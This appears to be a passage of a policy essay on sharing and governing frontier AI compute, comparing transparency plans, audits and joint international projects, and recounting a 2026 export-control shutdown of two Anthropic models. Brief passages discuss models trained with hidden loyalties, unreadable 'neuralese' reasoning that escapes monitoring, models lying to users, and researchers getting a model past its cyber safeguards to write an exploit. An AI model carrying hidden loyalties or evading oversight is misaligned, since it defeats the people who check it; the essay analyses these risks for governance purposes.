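Access to the same model would not make these bodies equally powerful. A company might run a million copies on its own chips, while a parliamentary committee could afford only a hundred. The committee could still test the model for hidden loyalties, but it could hardly match the company's work on strategy or cyber defence. An effective rule would therefore have to reserve compute for the overseers as well as give them access to the model.

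Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others would be harder to remove if companies had introduced them efficiently and made a convincing case for them. The safeguards are designed for democracies and would do little to help a country without a frontier developer.

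### What companies would publish under Plan A

*AI 2040* calls its much broader requirement "total research transparency". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in the July 2026 essay *Total research transparency would be nice* that it would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run.

Companies would publish their algorithms, code and documentation but keep model weights, customers' information and much of the training data secret. Even a company's own researchers could not look at the weights directly.

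The licensed sites would contain two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but nothing could leave these data centres except checked answers from the approved models. Research data centres would handle training and experiments, and would also run any AI that helped develop other AI. Several companies would have buildings on the same research campus, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure every company recorded its work.

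The records would go into three databases:

| Database | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, the activity inside models, some training data and some training settings | No human |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out | People on the campus; others can ask for parts of it |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the campus | Everyone |

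About one megabyte of data per second could leave the campus. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and whatever they took out would also go into the public database, where others could read it for free. The plan predicts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

The limit is meant mainly to stop theft of the weights, but it would not be enough alone. A trillion-byte model could be sent in about 12 days at one megabyte per second. Astral Codex Ten says such a theft would take decades, but ten years at that speed would be enough to send 315 trillion bytes. The public copy is probably the better protection, because a thief would have to hide the weights in data that anyone could examine, and would give everyone else a copy too.

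Outsiders could buy compute in the research data centres. They could experiment on a half-trained model, follow its progress during training or ask an AI to analyse the records. This would give university researchers much more than they get from ordinary access to a finished model. But they would still have to pay, so a large company could run far more experiments.

### How much would leak under the alternatives

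The plan considers three other arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much of the progress in algorithms would become known outside under each. It stresses that these estimates do not come from security experts.

| Arrangement | What outsiders would learn | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, with some details removed | 47% |
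| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| A halt to large-scale AI research | Nothing new, because there would be no new algorithms | None |

Even full publication would not spread all progress. Some of it depends on huge collections of training tasks or on software designed for particular chips, and other developers can't easily copy these.

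If the estimates are roughly right, they strengthen the case for publication. Under filtered transparency, researchers would go home knowing the new methods, so nearly half of these would get out anyway. Publication would raise that share by 20 percentage points, but it would let independent experts check a company's safety claims. Confining the researchers would keep far more secret, but governments and the public would have to rely on a few auditors whom they could hardly question.

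The result depends heavily on the figure for filtered transparency. If careful security could reduce that figure to 20%, publication would give covert projects much more than they would otherwise get.

### Why publication might spread power

AI companies compete partly through methods that their rivals don't know. If companies had to publish these methods, weaker rivals could copy them, and Plan A's ceiling on capabilities would give those rivals time to catch up. Customers could then choose between similar models from several countries. A government would find it harder to use AI to mislead its citizens if they could consult a foreign model.

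Companies would also gain less from developing risky methods in secret. The plan's example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. Many researchers value written reasoning because they can monitor it, but a company may work on neuralese anyway for fear that a rival will do so first. If all research were public, the company could see whether any rival was developing neuralese, and it could not keep the method to itself if it succeeded.

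A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks it underestimates the advantage of being first, because the company that invents a method will understand it before anyone else and may have a product ready sooner. That seems right, so publication would probably weaken the incentive to race without removing it.

Publication could also expose hidden loyalties. Rivals, academics and foreign monitors could search the code and training records for signs that a company or government had taught a model to secretly serve it. According to the plan, this would practically end the danger. That seems too confident, because some training data would stay in the database that no human can read, and someone could hide the loyalty there. Inspectors would need a trustworthy AI, or some other method, to check that data.

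### How much of the American advantage would remain

A simple calculation gives an idea of what China would gain. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China and is eight months ahead in algorithms, which become six times as efficient each year. Its effective advantage is then:

5 × 6^(8/12) = 5 × 3.3 = 16.5

If both countries used the same algorithms, the advantage would fall to a factor of five. With the 7-to-1 compute ratio from the customs data, it would fall from 23 to seven.

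The calculation assumes that gains from compute and algorithms multiply, and that Chinese developers could make full use of the published methods immediately. It also treats the eight-month lead as a lead in algorithms alone, although the available estimates compare finished models.

Eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far China's finished models trail American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI evaluation centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. At the end of November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

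China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the smallest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. The gap also varies by subject. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

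The table repeats the calculation for these leads. The last column assumes that publication would remove only two thirds of the lead in algorithms, in line with the authors' 67% estimate.

| American lead | Advantage without sharing | Advantage if two thirds of the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 times | 6 times |
| 7 months | 14 times | 7 times |
| 8 months | 16.5 times | 7.4 times |
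| 9 months | 19 times | 8 times |
| 14 months | 40 times | 10 times |

These figures probably overstate the effect of publication. Chinese models are behind partly because their developers have less compute, so the calculation counts some of the compute gap twice.

As a rough correction, if the compute used for frontier models grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the combined improvement is 24-fold a year, or a factor of about 8.3 over eight months. If compute accounts for a factor of five, algorithms account for only the remaining 1.7, a lead of between three and four months. Publication would then reduce the advantage from 8.3 to five, a much smaller change than from 16.5 to five.

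The correction could be too large, because distillation may bring Chinese models closer to the frontier than their developers' own methods would. But in both versions, most of the gap that remains after publication comes from chips, which publication doesn't redistribute.

Publication would probably do more to equalise American companies than countries, because compute is less unequal among those companies. It would help a country with very few chips least, much as free patents did little for the makers of telephone equipment after the Bell settlement. If a government required publication without limiting capabilities, the companies with the most chips could even gain, since smaller developers would lose the advantage of better methods.

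### Would it help covert projects and criminals?

A covert project could read everything that lawful companies published. When the Chinese company in *AI 2040* makes its advance in continual learning, the whole world finds out at once, which the scenario calls a "huge gift" to any covert project. A commenter on the plan objected that nobody could undo publication if it turned out to be a mistake. Another warned that people could use new methods to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable, perhaps without a large data centre.

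In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic called for much more secrecy. He wanted to require security clearances for researchers and make sharing advanced methods a serious crime, as it is for some knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons. He argued that AI advanced mainly because researchers gave their ideas away. His main example was Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

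Another participant replied that secrecy would not stop those most likely to cheat. Under the critic's proposal, Chinese officials would still work in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, so both governments would learn of any highly efficient method and could use it secretly. The critic accepted that this would be very dangerous, but thought it better than letting everyone have the method. Someone who had helped write the plan added that limits on what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

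Plan A relies mainly on slowing the discovery of new algorithms and limiting the chips available to covert projects. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team said a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI as good as top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

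*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that a tenth of the compute would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a thirtieth of the compute, it would be about 14 times slower, with a range of 6 to 22. Larsen says the team behind the plan disagreed about covert projects while writing it and remains very uncertain.

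The forecasts are less reassuring about criminals, who might need only an existing model and a better way to use it. Filtered transparency would let the two governments withhold an especially dangerous method. The paper estimates that many methods would still leak, but a delay could give others time to prepare.

### Company property and the American lead

Publication would destroy much of the value of companies' secret methods. Séb Krier, who used to work on policy for the British government, objected that Plan A would weaken property rights and the incentive to invest. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that profits would fall sharply, and one aim of the plan is for companies to spend less on racing for new algorithms. But the loss gives the most influential companies a strong reason to oppose the plan, and their governments might have to compensate them.

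Krier also cited Epoch AI's finding that algorithms had become less important relative to compute since about 2018. If this is still true, companies would lose less by publishing, but their rivals would also gain less. Anthropic, however, recently attributed most of the growth in its own models' capabilities to better algorithms.

He worried more broadly that the plan would give governments too much power. The authors answered that the US government can already find out what happens in American data centres and take control of a company in an emergency. Publication would let citizens see what their government sees. This is a good argument for publishing research, but it doesn't justify permanent taps on the network cables.

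The United States would also give up part of its lead. Some commentators doubt that any deal could satisfy both countries, because China would not accept permanent inferiority and the United States would insist on staying ahead. Publishing algorithms might make a compromise easier, because China would gain a great deal while the United States kept its larger stock of chips. But the United States could still think it had given away too much, and China could object to the remaining fivefold gap.

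### Tests that companies would rather avoid

The plan acknowledges that publication could weaken some safety research. If every result were public, a company might avoid testing for behaviour that would embarrass it, such as a model lying to its users, and prefer tests that its models were sure to pass. It would have less to fear if it showed its results only to auditors and other developers.

Outsiders' right to run experiments would partly make up for tests a company avoided, because a university or competitor could run them instead. This would work best for problems people already suspected. A company's own staff might be the only people to notice an unexpected problem, and they would have less reason to investigate it. A regulator could also require certain tests, so that a company would not look worse than its rivals just for running them.

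### Cotra's case for outside audits

Cotra would like total transparency but doesn't expect it, because powerful companies would have to give up very valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside audits is likely instead, and her organisation has already tried a version of it.

In May 2026 METR published a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered its questions. METR had to show that each question was clearly connected to this risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. It could ask whether any of their models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no. But it had little chance of discovering a danger nobody had thought of.

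Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information before publication. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. When the group later talked to other experts, those experts raised many points the group had missed.

Cotra thinks audits could still achieve a lot, especially if auditors worked inside the companies instead of sending them questionnaires. They could then follow up on anything unexpected without having to justify each question in advance. Audits would be far easier to introduce than total transparency, since they need neither a treaty with China nor the publication of trade secrets. But they would do much less to reduce concentration, because a smaller company could not use an auditor's findings to build a competing model.

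## Joint frontier projects: adding a developer or merging the leaders

Audits and published research would leave every frontier model with the company that trained it, and therefore under the authority of that company's government. In June 2026 a US government order made two leading American models unavailable worldwide, and the government took 18 days to lift it. A country that wants to avoid losing access this way could become part-owner of a developer. Some proposals would have mid-sized countries build a new developer together, while others would merge the leading American projects into one owned by several countries.

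### How two models disappeared in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Reportedly, Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about this, and about a day later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

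From that moment Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

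On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

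By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that matter for national security, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

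The models probably hadn't become much more dangerous in those few days. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that result, but a person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had itself tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

### The legal power behind the order

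Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a clause of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal doubts. The first rule concerns a list of countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that access makes distillation possible.

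In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and a month later Rasser still considered the question unsettled.

The government needed very little internal agreement to act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

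### What the cut-off meant for other countries

Foreign customers had no warning and no part in the talks. A hospital in London needed the same licence as an army laboratory in Beijing. When the government relaxed the order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners.

European politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders called for AI that Europe controls, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts also asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

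Access has remained conditional since then. Around the time Fable returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review such models through a standard process and work towards mutual recognition with allies. That would make decisions more predictable, but the American government would still make them.

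The practical damage in June was limited because customers could use an older Claude model or switch to another company. A government might not have those choices if it had built its public services around one model, or if only one developer were left at the frontier.

### The Oxford blueprint: building another developer

Abecassis and colleagues don't name the bridge powers that would join their proposed project. Their examples of available hardware are European, but the drafters also include Canadian, South Korean and Indian experts.

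The economic argument for pooling is that countries can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether a million people or a billion will use it. Ten countries that share one model can each pay a tenth. They can also share the cost of having experts write and check training data, which companies usually keep private. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

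Abecassis and colleagues outline how the project might work, and leave the founding members to settle the details:

- **Sites.** A few core facilities would bring researchers together, and computing centres in other member countries would support them.
- **Contributions.** Members could give money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave.
- **Management.** Member governments would oversee appointed leaders, who could act without waiting for everyone to agree.
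- **Results.** Members could license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. They would also need rules for sharing trade secrets, since AI developers rely on these more than on patents.
- **Research.** The project would bet on new methods and on reliability, where it would not have to match American spending.

Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper option of copying the leaders a few months later. They argue that the leaders would earn most of the profits and reinvest them, every business in the follower's economy would work with weaker tools, and the follower would need constant subsidies just to avoid falling further behind.

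### Could the project afford the frontier?

The blueprint has no total budget. It gives projections, based on past growth, for the largest single training run and the largest cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

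Abecassis and colleagues warn that these figures are unreliable and that leading companies may run several such projects a year. They compare these costs with more than €20 billion of EU commitments.

The cluster projections already look too low. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus data centres could cost $15 billion a year, more than the projected price of buying the largest cluster of 2027. At that rate the EU's €20 billion would last less than two years. At 2025 prices, $5.7 billion would buy about 180,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of six times as many. Newer chips give more compute per dollar, so the difference in cost is less than sixfold, but probably still large.

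Europe's hardware plans are modest by the same standard. The blueprint relies on five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, the five together would have less than half the capacity Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

Training a single model may be much easier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which already has 24,000 chips, would need about four months if each chip matched an H100 and the machine did no other work.

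Adding a developer is difficult because a new project would need compute for the experiments before a training run and for serving customers afterward, as well as for the run itself. It would also need good methods. Companies such as Anthropic keep theirs secret, so the project would have to discover its own.

The blueprint therefore depends heavily on recruiting the right people. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope good salaries and a public mission would bring many of these researchers home. But the count includes people who moved to California long ago, and a highly cited academic may not know how to run a frontier training project.

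Their examples of low-cost success, DeepSeek and France's Mistral, came close to the frontier without reaching it. A well-funded joint project could probably do the same. The June episode suggests that such a model would reduce members' dependence, although Abecassis and colleagues think only a model competitive with the best would do so. A model several months behind would still have worked while Fable was off, much as Opus 4.8 did. It would protect its owners against losing service, but not against a rival with much better hacking tools.

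The project would also need American chips. Washington could delay the project's next cluster by sending Nvidia the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. But chips already in Germany or France would still work, so the members would keep the model they had, a protection that foreign users of Fable lacked.

### Belfield's partnership: merging with the United States

Belfield would include the United States from the start. His public-private partnership would bring together the American government, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada, and companies including Nvidia, TSMC, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

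He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies paid part of the cost and got access in line with their contributions, while the United States led the work and got the aircraft first. The particle physics laboratory CERN is a more popular model for joint AI projects, but its research has little military use. The F-35 comparison is less encouraging in another respect, because the programme became notorious for delays and extra costs.

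Belfield describes five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies will already have bought the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model. Members use it over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country receive the weights under strict security.
3. If the pilot works, members pay for a larger cluster with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years.
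4. The remaining private and national projects join. Nobody bans them from working alone, but chipmakers sell their newest products first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Other developers can buy the chips once the partnership has moved on to better ones.
5. The partnership makes agreements with rivals such as China, which could inspect it but not join.

The fourth phase turns the partnership into a merger. A company that stayed outside could still adapt the partnership's models or train smaller ones, but its chips would always be a generation behind.

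Belfield ranks this partnership against private companies and a purely American government project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. But he thinks the American project would be more secure, and he puts the partnership last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says they don't settle the question.

Allies could offer more than money. Several are essential to the chip industry, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity. If the United States shut them out, they could threaten to build their own project. Belfield doubts they would go through with it, because the Asian allies rely on American military protection against China.

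### Intelsat and votes by share

Intelsat, a satellite organisation from the 1960s, is a more detailed example of shared control, described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. It invited other countries to join because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed ground stations abroad.

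The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept it above half however many countries joined. But for 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed members with another 12.5% of the votes to agree, which had to include some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members were still divided after 60 days, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

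The system covered every inhabited continent by 1969. In 1973, a permanent agreement replaced the temporary founding one. It capped the American share at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The United States had expected to lose this much control when it signed the first agreement.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China could more easily join later as an ordinary member.

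The shares would divide like this:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the project's rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which would have no vote | 23% |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This lead would give the project time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. Non-member countries that did not train frontier models could buy access and would get a share of the profits. Members would cut off AI-related trade with other non-members.

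Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project. That limit is probably too high to give the project its intended monopoly, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth as much. The organisation could lower the limit.

### Putting the world's frontier compute under one organisation

A more radical proposal from 2026 would move most frontier compute, including the chips that run finished models, into a few secure sites under a new international organisation. Developers could use more than a set amount of compute for research only at these sites. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and improving defences against its misuse. As conditions became more stable, members would get more of the compute back under quotas that took account of population and need.

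The organisation would have a strong executive, as did the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up after the Second World War to run their coal and steel industries jointly. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off dangerous projects without anyone else's consent. The sites would be far from cities, so that a country could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

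Under this rule the United States could not veto action against itself, but hostile governments might find it easy to assemble 30% of the members and halt everyone's work. The larger problem is getting the United States to join, since it would have to hand over control of most of the world's AI compute. Under the plan, countries such as France and Britain would press it to join, partly by announcing in advance what kinds of AI development might make them intervene. If the United States ignored these warnings, those countries would have to back down or start the kind of crisis the organisation is meant to prevent.

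### One project or several

Belfield acknowledges that his fourth phase would take the West "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". But the companies would no longer race each other, so the single project could stop when its tests found something alarming. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch. The allies would also have to know when a large training run began, so the American government would find it harder to start one in secret.

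Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions how large these benefits would be. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulators could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Amazon's report on Fable 5 is an example of such checking, though Rasser objects that the government acted on a company's claim without a trusted way to test it.

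The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Politicians who had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also struggle to order a pause. A single project could spend more on security, but it would attract more determined spies.

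It is clearer that merging the leaders would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models to survive, whereas a monopoly can keep its best ones for itself and its government. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty in its models, and the project would probably work more closely with the US president than any of several companies could. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could later withdraw that permission. If one project had been the only frontier developer in June 2026, Lutnick's letter would have left customers with no comparable American model to switch to.

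Forethought's researchers concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they were very unsure. Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, but still treats concentrated power as one of that project's main risks. These positions are compatible if foreign governments can restrain the United States in a way that American companies and courts can't.

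An additional developer avoids most of this problem, but it would give the leaders another competitor to race against and add another party to any treaty limiting frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible public project would attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies, and so push those companies to behave better.

### Would the safeguards bind the strongest member?

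Each design offers some protection against a member that tries to take over:

| Design | Main protection | What the strongest member could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford blueprint | Several countries fund the project and host its computers | Seize the core facilities on its own soil |
| Belfield's partnership | Allies can object or leave, and Congress and the courts supervise | Continue alone, because the clusters are in the United States |
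| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Major decisions need broad support, and every founder's leaders can use the off switches | Block any vote to enforce the rules against it |
| International compute organisation | A minority of members can switch off dangerous projects | Refuse to join, or take over sites on its territory |

The blueprint's members would be the most evenly matched. Germany or France might host the main laboratory, but neither has most of the world's chips, and either would need the other members' money to continue.

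Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions in his partnership after informing or consulting the allies. The allies' right to leave would matter most early on, when the project still needed their money and chipmaking equipment. He mentions the precedent of the American atomic bomb project. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no say in its decisions and could not share the bomb after the war.

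The June order raises a more immediate problem for any project based in the United States, because it applied even to foreigners who worked for Anthropic. A similar order could lock British or Japanese scientists out of a model their governments had paid for, unless the founding treaty protected them and the US government honored it.

Forethought's voting rules look stronger than Belfield's consultations. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree.

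The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote requirement, which would be a weak limit. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, which carries no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could make every major decision alone. The second condition would prevent this, as would a cap on American votes like Intelsat's in 1973.

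Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. This would protect a stored model well, but chips need unencrypted weights to run it, so once the founders had unlocked the model, a government that controlled the building might be able to copy it. The off switches would then have to work against people with physical access to the chips, and engineers have not yet shown that they can build such hardware.

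The partners' bargaining power might also disappear if the project succeeded. Intelsat always needed other countries' ground stations, which gave the United States a reason to keep its promise to renegotiate. A country with AGI might soon need much less from its partners, because the AI could replace their scientists and perhaps help replace their chip factories. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that, after very rapid progress, the first project to build AGI might be able to choose whether to give power back.

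The draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, to agree on permanent rules. The other members would have much more leverage to insist on a fair share of control if the deadline came before AGI.

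## What the United States, China and the United Nations have offered

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to let foreigners inspect its data centres or to make its companies share their models. Both have made smaller promises, and the United Nations has set up bodies to study and discuss AI. Of the measures below, only the American export controls are binding, and they are meant to keep compute away from China.

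| Measure | Legal force | Effect on compute or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls | Binding on companies | Decide which foreigners can buy or rent advanced chips |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies hire auditors for their own safety controls |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill that Congress has not passed | Would pause advanced AI development in the United States |
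| China's action plan and proposed AI organisation | Not binding | Promise help with computing infrastructure and open models, with no limit on Chinese clusters |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Not binding | Produce reports and discussion |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political promises | Allow warnings about AI incidents, which nobody has defined |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | One company's own promise | Let outsiders examine how it trains models |

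### Voluntary audits in the United States

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the first deadlines, which Reuters reported on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before anyone has decided what they should check.

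The Accord covers developers better than it covers compute. Of the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out some of the largest clusters, did not. An international register would need information from all three.

The White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But the vice president said at the launch that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

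Companies already share some models with the American government before release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for this sharing, which gives federal agencies priority access through a confidential process. Early access may help the government find dangers, but it does nothing for other countries and gives a few American officials knowledge that the American public lacks.

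Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. According to Reason magazine, Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

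The bill has a similar aim to MIRI's draft treaty, but an American law would stop only developers within American reach. China would get American restraint that it might otherwise have had to bargain for. Supporters could reply that stopping first would make the United States easier to trust, since nobody could suspect it of using negotiations to pull further ahead. That might help to start talks, but the United States would have less to offer in them.

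The administration rejects international oversight in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. He repeated the point at India's AI summit in February 2026 and offered other countries American technology as a route to "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight, so relying on American models gives a country much less sovereignty than the term implies.

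Other governments have moved some way towards the American position. MeriTalk noted that the Indian summit's declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". In September 2026 the G20 countries, including China, endorsed non-binding principles that encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators. An international inspectorate for data centres would be a new regulator with unusually strong powers.

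### What China offers, and to whom

China's government speaks much more favorably of global governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for more computing infrastructure, open-source tools, common technical standards, safety testing and training for developing countries, with the UN as the main forum. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

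Little of this would bind China itself. The action plan doesn't specify how much compute China would share, limit the size of training runs or let an outside body enter a Chinese data centre. Chinese law requires companies to register many public AI services with the government, which is more than most American developers have to do, but the information goes to Chinese officials. The new organisation could in theory acquire inspectors later, but they would have to inspect China, its host and largest member, on behalf of countries that rely on Chinese technology.

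Model weights are the most substantial thing China shares. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them whatever the Chinese government later decides. The American government has offered other countries nothing that would be as hard to withdraw. But the Chinese companies publish by choice and could keep their next models private.

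China can offer much less compute, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese developers are themselves short of chips. A partner in Africa or Central Asia might get a capable Chinese model and help adapting it, but probably not a large cluster to run it on.

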